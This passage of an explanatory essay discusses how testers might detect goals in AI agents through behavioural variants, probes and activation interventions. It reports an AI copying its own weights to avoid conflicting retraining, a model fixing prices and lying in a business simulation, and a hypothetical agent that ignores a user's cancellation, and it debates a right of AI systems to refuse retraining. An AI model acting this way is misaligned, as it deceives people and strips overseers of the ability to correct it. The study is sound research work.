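| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked often enough to make this comparison necessary. But the learned patterns worked much better, so the agent's plans influence what it does. In the successful runs, the agent still got every box onto a target, so the intervention had changed its route but not the outcome it was steering towards.

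A model-free algorithm produced the Sokoban agent, which plans, even though model-free learning is usually associated with habit and model-based learning with goal-directed control. A tester therefore can't infer from a booking agent's training algorithm that it has only habits. The evidence that the Sokoban agent evaluates its plans consists mainly of individual examples, so it is weaker than the evidence that the agent follows them.

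### Planning a rhyme

Language models write one token at a time, but a rhyming line is easier to write well if the writer knows early how it will end. In Anthropic's example, Claude 3.5 Haiku follows a line ending in "grab it" with one ending in "starving rabbit". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that features representing possible rhymes became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed these features and activated one for a different word, the line ended differently. The same intervention at other positions had no effect.

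*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard for planning. The representation of a planned word must help cause both that word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For example, a representation of "accountant" leads them to write "an" rather than "a", and erasing it changes what they write. In rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large models seldom planned far ahead.

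The stricter standard also suits goals. If a booking agent represents a cheap ticket as its goal, that representation should influence the sorting and searching before the purchase, as well as the purchase itself.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a particularly clear gap between the information present in a model and the information it uses. They gave models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families the first line of a couplet, such as one ending in "fright". They then used probes to predict the last word of the second line from the model's activations. In the largest model tested from each family, probes at the line break did this much better than probes at the positions just after the break.

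They then copied in activations from a run with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, copying one layer at the line break caused up to 63% of completions to rhyme with the line from the other run. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, this had almost no effect. Those two models still relied on the last word of the first line, and copying activations there did change their rhymes. All three models had encoded the rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma was using it there.

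*What's the plan?* (2026) reports that adding patterns to activations altered planning in 23 open-weight models. This need not conflict with the finding about Gemma, because Ma and Rui could also redirect the other models by intervening at the right word.

A plan for a rhyme lasts only for a line of verse. Even models that form such plans might not maintain the goal of finding a low price through an hour of searching for flights.

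### Can a probe find a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers can find goals by probing. One of their reasons is multiple realisability, which means that different systems can implement the same goal in completely different ways. For example, a researcher who knew how Gemma-3-27B arrives at a rhyme would look in the wrong place in Llama-3.1-70B. Even a single system might pursue one goal by several methods.

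To demonstrate the difficulty of finding goals inside a model, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. In both tasks, a network had to sort points into two groups that a straight boundary could separate. Probes used to identify each network's task from its weights did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

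The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because its probes take raw weights as input, and very different weights can compute exactly the same function. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Weights of 2 and 3 multiply the input by 6, and so do weights of −1 and −6, while weights of −2 and 3 multiply it by −6. A linear probe that is given the two weights separately can't reliably tell whether their product is positive or negative, even though multiplying them gives the answer immediately.

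Rajcic and Søgaard's networks were also linear, so multiplying a network's layers together would have summarised what it did to its inputs. If the two tasks required different boundaries, this summary should have shown which task the network had learned. In that case, the weights contained the information but the probes failed to extract it.

The studies of grids, Sokoban and rhymes avoid this problem because they read activations, and they train separate probes for each model. Sorting points is also a poor substitute for pursuing a goal, because these networks' answers, like AlexNet's, had no effect on the inputs that followed. Still, a probe that works on one kind of page may fail on another if the booking agent has several ways of comparing prices, so the tester should try the probe on kinds of pages that she left out of its training.

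Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the environment partly determines what a system's goal is. A mouse could be searching for cheese while representing it only as something yellow. A booking agent might represent "the smallest number next to the word *total*". On most sites, that would lead it to the lowest price, but on a site that also lists "total travel time", it could lead to the shortest flight. A tester who found that representation inside the network would have to look at the pages the agent would use to know which outcome it led to.

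She might also search for the wrong kind of state. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research by El-Gaby and colleagues on mice whose neurons tracked the animals' progress through a task. An animal or a booking agent might reach its goal by tracking progress this way, without separately representing the goal.

### Why internal findings need behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that even a state that guides behaviour can be hard to interpret. Suppose researchers find a state that tracks whether the model treats a sentence as true. It might be a belief, or it might be what philosophers call acceptance. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Because acceptance depends on what is at stake and belief depends on the evidence, researchers have to vary both and observe what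 the system does to tell which one they have found.

The philosopher Williams argued that a planned rhyme is not quite an intention, partly because a rival rhyme continues to influence the line. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out one plan while keeping another available. If a state representing a €99 ticket remains active while the booking agent buys an €89 one, the agent may be undecided or may have a backup plan. To tell which, the tester could repeat the run several times, making the €89 ticket sell out in some of them. An agent with a backup plan should buy the €99 ticket only when the cheaper one is gone, while an undecided agent should sometimes buy it even when the cheaper one is available.

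Friedman and Duede go further, proposing that scientists can answer many pressing questions about language models by observing them in varied contexts, while largely setting aside whether they have mental states. This is often good advice for testing the booking agent, since moving a "Best price" label is much easier than training a probe. But a tester can observe behaviour only in contexts that someone has tried. If she had known the medical AIs' different beliefs about blood pressure, she would have known which context to try next.

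### An internal test of receptivity and reactivity

Interpretability researchers are now using such methods in practice. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that should produce benefits within 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Such translation matters because models can do more and more without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools in production, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

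In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe preliminary improvements to a "lens" that reads out the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. Such a lens might show that the booking agent represents a baggage charge that does not appear in its notes. The tester would still have to intervene to find out whether the charge influences the purchase.

With access to the activations, she could run an internal version of the test for receptivity and reactivity:

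1. **Train a probe for total price.** She uses pages on which the total varies independently of the ticket's row, its advertised fare and any labels.
2. **Measure internal receptivity.** She counts how often the probe reads the correct total when a page includes an extra charge.
3. **Measure internal reactivity.** She leaves the page unchanged, copies in the price state from a run with a different charge, and records how often the purchase changes.
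4. **Run a control.** She copies the same state from a page that adds only an irrelevant charge, such as the one for golf clubs.

In an invented example, a page offers an €89 fare with a €40 charge and a €99 fare without extras. The agent normally buys the €99 ticket in 160 of 200 runs. When the tester copies in the price state from a page without the €40 charge, the agent buys that ticket in only 30 of 200 runs, compared with 156 under the control. Copying in the price state therefore lowers the rate of buying the €99 ticket by 65 percentage points, and the control lowers it by 2.

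The internal scores would be most useful where the agent's notes and purchases disagree. In the earlier worked example, the agent mentioned an extra charge but didn't switch tickets in 62 runs. If the probe reads the total without the charge in 40 of these, the agent may only have copied a phrase from the page into its notes. Millière and Buckner suggest checking whether an internal error caused a mistake by correcting the state and seeing whether the mistake disappears. If the agent switches once the tester corrects the price state, its failure was probably one of receptivity. In the other 22 runs, the probe would read the full price, so the failure was more likely one of reactivity.

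An intervention that changes nothing is harder to interpret. GPT-OSS-20B's moves clearly depended on the grid, but copying single layers never changed them. In Gemma-3-27B, intervening on any one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, had no measurable effect, but intervening on five heads together produced the other rhyme in 46% of completions. If copying the price state has no effect on the booking agent, the tester should not conclude that the agent ignores the price until she has tried a wider intervention and checked whether changing the price on the page makes the agent switch.

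## Judging systems on which the tests disagree

A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. Comparing six very different systems shows which tests a system can easily pass without being goal-directed, and whether a system has to respond to reasons in order to pursue a goal.

The thermostat in this comparison turns on a heater whenever the room is colder than 20°C, and the chess engine chooses moves by searching ahead. The habit-driven learner is the CoinRun agent that had always found the coin at the far right and kept running there after researchers moved it. For this agent, the goal in question is getting the coin.

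The lookup table comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) describes a version in which a robot looks up each sentence it hears in an enormous table and gives the reply a person called Val would have given. Nobody could tell the robot from Val in conversation, but Block denies that it is intelligent, because intelligence depends on the process behind the replies. The booking version stores the right ticket for every possible page, along with notes explaining the choice.

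The chat model is Qwen 2.5 7B, which had to spot hazards in clinical cases that doctors wrote for *Interpretability without actionability* (2026). The language-model agent is GPT-OSS-20B in its grid, which Okcu, Wang and colleagues studied further in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026).

In the table, M marks a measurement, D marks something that follows from the system's definition, and G marks a guess.

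| System | Recognises reasons | Acts on them | Adapts when the route to the goal changes | Endorses its goal | Goal predicts its behaviour | Internal state guides action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Temperature only (D) | Temperature only (D) | No (D) | No (D) | Yes (D) | Yes (D) |
| Chess engine | Only in chess (D) | Only in chess (D) | Within the rules it knows (D) | No (D) | Yes (D) | Yes (D) |
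| Habit-driven learner | Perhaps (G) | No (M) | No (M) | No (D) | Only on familiar levels (M) | Perhaps (G) |
| Lookup table | Appears to (D) | Yes (D) | Yes (D) | Appears to (D) | Yes (D) | No (D) |
| Chat model | Hazards readable from activations (M) | Flags 45.1% of hazards (M) | Perhaps (G) | Perhaps (G) | Partly (G) | Edits did not correct errors (M) |
| Language-model agent | Key and door status readable from activations (M) | Usually (M) | Fetches a key for a locked door (M) | Perhaps (G) | Mostly (M) | Edits had little effect (M) |

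The lookup table fails only the test in the last column. The measurements for the two language models come from small models and short tasks. In the grids with a key, for example, the agent had at most 30 moves, so we can only guess how well an agent would keep to a goal through a day's work.

The entries also depend on which goal the tester has in mind. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) notes that even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°C". It concludes that whether a system meaningfully has a goal nearly always depends on an arbitrary reference point. But the choice need not be arbitrary for someone with a practical question. A customer who wants cheap flights has good reason to ask about prices, and once she has chosen that goal, what the agent buys when prices change is a matter of fact.

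### Can a system pursue a goal without responding to reasons?

A thermostat keeps a room near 20°C in all weathers and turns the heater back on when someone opens a window. It seems to pursue an outcome without recognising any reasons. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) follows Dennett and grants it at most the belief that "something is too something", because it can't distinguish rooms from anything else.

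The thermostat arguably does respond to a reason. If its goal is 20°C, cold air is an instrumental reason to turn on the heater, and cold air makes it do so. Whether this counts as recognising a reason depends on what recognition requires. If it requires understanding the reason as a reason, the thermostat and the chess engine show that a system can pursue a goal without recognising reasons. If it requires only a state that tracks the reason and changes behaviour accordingly, every goal-directed system recognises some instrumental reasons, almost by definition. A tester who wants to predict behaviour needs only this weaker kind of recognition.

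A system can respond to reasons about how to pursue a goal without responding to reasons to give it up. Suppose a booking agent keeps searching for the cheapest flight after its user has cancelled her trip, and nothing she writes will stop it. When one travel site closes, it finds another. It resembles Frankfurt's wanton, who can be very good at getting what he wants but never considers whether to want it. Testers who offered the agent only reasons to stop would conclude that it was unresponsive, and might miss the kind of goal-directedness that should worry them most.

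### Can a system respond to reasons without pursuing a goal?

An adviser might weigh any reason a user gives it. If she mentioned her suitcase, it would recommend the €99 fare instead of the €89 one. If she bought the €89 ticket anyway, it would do nothing, and it would advise the next user just as carefully on how to spend as much as possible.

Frankish makes the strongest case that chat models are like this. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the novelist Balzac, including where to go to visit the town where Balzac was married. Frankish argues that predicting its answers requires ascribing to it the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. But he sees no grounds for ascribing a desire to inform or persuade anyone, because such desires serve needs and a language model has no needs. He thinks its only desire is to play what he calls the chat game, producing replies that are cooperative by human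 standards. He describes such models as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but hardly any desires.

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from theories that tie the mind to a living body. It argues that a language model isn't an autonomous agent because the model's own activity doesn't create or sustain it, it doesn't generate its own goals, and it isn't fully the source of its interactions. The model can perform tasks that have a purpose without having that purpose itself.

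The argument from needs would also rule out saying that a chess engine seeks checkmate, because an engine has no needs either. Frankish ascribes to the engine only a desire to play chess, but "it seeks checkmate" predicts its moves better, since a player who merely wanted to play could make legal moves and lose. Similarly, the chat game poorly explains what some newer models do with tools. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. "It seeks profit" explains both behaviors better than a desire to produce cooperative replies.

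Still, the adviser shows that a system can respond to reasons without pursuing the outcome they favour. To pursue that outcome, it must also steer towards it in different situations. A tester can check this by having the user misunderstand the advice and seeing whether the adviser notices and explains again. If it does, it may be pursuing her understanding, but if it never follows up, it may only be producing good replies.

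### Is the responsiveness only apparent?

Keshet would say that none of these systems really responds to reasons. Even a reasoning model that writes several candidate solutions chooses among them, in Keshet's view, by likelihood, consistency or an external score, not by recognising reasons as reasons.

Keshet is right that sampling isn't choosing, but if adding a baggage charge raises the probability of buying the €99 ticket from 6% to 82%, sampling doesn't explain the increase. The model computes those probabilities before the program samples from them, so the test measures the part of the process that depends on the charge.

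Keshet also holds that a model's outputs have only derived intentionality, the kind of meaning that a thermometer's reading gets from the people who read it. One reason is that a model trained on text alone never connects its words to the world. This point is weaker for a booking agent, because when it outputs "€99", money leaves an account and the agent receives a receipt.

Keshet's third complaint is that models don't treat their outputs as commitments. A model may say that people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them. This is a good reason not to hold the model responsible for its moral views, but it would be evidence that the agent lacks a goal only if the agent's purchases were as inconsistent as its statements.

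*Against Coercion* sets a much lower standard, holding that weak reasons-responsiveness is enough for the rational side of agency. As evidence that current models show some, it points out that developers ask them to be helpful, honest and harmless. These demands often conflict, as they do for someone asked to judge a friend's mediocre novel, and the paper argues that no fixed algorithm could handle such cases. It then suggests that a system that can respond to other people's reasons could also respond to its own.

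The adviser is one answer to that question, since it tracks everyone's reasons and may have none of its own. An experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, which the paper cites, provides better evidence. In one setting, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights elsewhere 35% to 80% of the time when it had information about new training that conflicted with its values, and 0.5% of the time when it did not. This resembles a comparison between a reason variant and a control, and the effect is large.

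But a booking agent that avoided only one absurd charge would also be weakly responsive, so the test in *Against Coercion* is too lenient a test of goal-directedness, and Keshet's is too strict.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises a further doubt. It argues that if researchers put an objective into a prompt, the resulting behaviour doesn't show that the objective belongs to the model. The paper compares this to the philosopher Donald Davidson's distinction between a reason that merely makes sense of an action and the reason that caused it. The argument is about whether the goal is the agent's own, and an agent may still pursue a goal that isn't.

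### Could the model be a lookup table?

A system could also appear responsive to reasons by repeating stored answers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes as its null hypothesis that language models only memorise and repeat patterns, and concludes that rejecting this hypothesis depends on studying how the models learn and how they work internally.

However, a complete table is physically impossible. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) notes that a table of every conversation up to a generous length would be finite but too large for the observable universe. Even a page listing 40 flights, each at one of 1,000 prices, has 1,000⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰ possible versions, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

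A smaller table must have gaps. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't answer 13 × 12. A tester can therefore test the system on combinations of fares and charges that are very unlikely to have appeared in training. Success would rule out a table with an entry for each whole page, but not a patchwork of memorised shortcuts, such as "avoid any fare that mentions baggage". Control variants and internal tests are better at exposing these shortcuts.

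### Is the agent a character?

The goal might also belong to a character the model plays. Marks and colleagues suggest that language models learn to simulate many characters from their training text, and that later training mainly refines one of them, the Assistant. They consider several possibilities:

- **Operating system:** the model only runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the characters.
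- **Masked shoggoth:** the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant as a means to them. A shoggoth is a monster from horror fiction.
- **Router:** a simple mechanism chooses which character to play. If it learned to choose whichever character kept users talking, the system would pursue engagement even though no character wanted it.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. A router that chose which character the model plays would be particularly hard to detect, because each character could pass a test while the choice between them served a hidden goal. The tester should therefore also vary the character and look for outcomes that stay the same.

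*ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the decisions of characters from books and scripts with what a model did at the same points without the persona. In three choices out of four, the model's default action was one the persona would accept. Where the two differed, the default was more cautious. A test of a "thrifty travel agent" might therefore mostly measure the model's usual habits, so the tester should repeat it without the persona.

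The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that there is a lasting character. Ten steps of a conversation may run in ten data centres, with only the transcript connecting them. Birch compares this to seeing a different doctor at every appointment and being told that they are all the same person because they share your notes. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, reply that copies of a model are more like doctors with identical memories and dispositions. They think that the user and the model create the character together, and that it is real because predicting the conversation requires ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly ties "quasi-agents" to conversation threads and not to models or hardware.

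When testing for goals, the tester can ignore which data centre does the work if every copy would buy the same ticket. But it matters if the company sends some steps to a different model, so the tester should check for this before treating the conversation as one agent.

### Reading mixed results

High receptivity with low reactivity suggests that a system has the relevant information but lacks the ability or the motive to use it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), the model Gemma2 27B had to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. It wrote out a suitable algorithm and identified the option the algorithm favoured in 89% of its rationales, but often did not choose that option.

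*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that letting an external program run the algorithm the model wrote gets around this gap. That suggests the model lacks ability. But if the program also makes the final choice, this workaround would hide a lack of motive too. A better test gives the model the program's result and lets the model choose.

The information may also be present without the system recognising it as a reason. A probe on Qwen's activations had a 98.2% probability of ranking a random hazardous case above a random harmless one, while Qwen's answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. *Interpretability without actionability* describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does, but the two percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the size of that gap.

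Okcu and colleagues offer a more careful measure. Their belief-action gap is the expected value of the best action, given the agent's estimated beliefs, minus the expected value of the action it took. Suppose an €89 ticket may carry a €40 charge, and the alternative costs €99. If a probe suggests that the booking agent considers the charge 80% likely, the first ticket has an expected cost of

0.8 × €129 + 0.2 × €89 = €121

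Buying it leaves a gap of €22. If the agent thinks the charge is only 20% likely, the expected cost is €97 and the gap is zero, so the purchase fits its beliefs and any mistake is in those beliefs.

When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned before moving, its average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, although the beliefs decoded from its activations became less certain. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then chose to move into it. But the researchers had to infer the agent's values from its moves, and their estimates predicted only 45.2% of new moves after reasoning, with four directions to choose from. Part of the gap may therefore reflect errors in these estimates. Okcu and colleagues also caution that the gap doesn't identify the cause of a failure.

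Low receptivity with high reactivity suggests that the agent either uses a reason it doesn't mention or follows a cue that usually accompanies the reason. GPT-OSS-20B may have been following such a cue, rather than responding to an instrumental reason, when it fetched a key it needed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that it also picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, and that when two routes were equally short, it took the one with a useless key 67% of the time.

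To distinguish missing ability from missing motive, a tester can take three steps:

1. **Test the parts separately.** If the agent can't add a charge to a fare when that is its only task, it lacks the ability. The capability-adjusted score builds on the same idea.
2. **Supply what is missing.** She gives the agent the correct totals. If it now buys the cheapest ticket, the calculation was the problem.
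3. **Make success require persistence.** Everitt and colleagues had models build a tower of 15 blocks that fell down at a certain height, then let them rebuild it or give up. A model that has shown it can build but gives up may lack motivation.

Persistence can mislead as well, because language models sometimes get stuck repeating an action. The tester should also make further attempts pointless and check that the agent stops.

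### Which mistake costs more?

When the concern is safety, overlooking a harmful goal is usually worse than suspecting one that isn't there. Everitt and colleagues call excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for an AI to use unethical means in pursuit of a longer-term goal. Let p be the probability that a system has a harmful goal. Treating it as if it does is worthwhile when

p × cost of overlooking the goal > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

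If overlooking the goal would do 20 times as much harm as taking needless precautions, precautions make sense once p, the probability that the system has the goal, exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Mixed results should then lead to tighter limits and more monitoring. When people rely on a system to have a goal, wrongly attributing that goal to it is the more harmful error. A hospital that wrongly believes its AI system pursues patients' safety may remove checks that it still needs.

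Mistakes about moral status could be very serious in either direction. If we fail to recognise a being that matters, we could harm it and all its copies. But Birch warns that millions of users will soon wrongly believe that their AI friends and partners are conscious. *Against Coercion* would give systems that qualify as natural agents a right not to be modified without their consent. Granting that right by mistake could prevent developers from retraining a dangerous system. Slight evidence of a goal may therefore justify inexpensive precautions for the system's sake, but a right to refuse retraining would require much stronger evidence, including evidence that having goals is enough for moral status.
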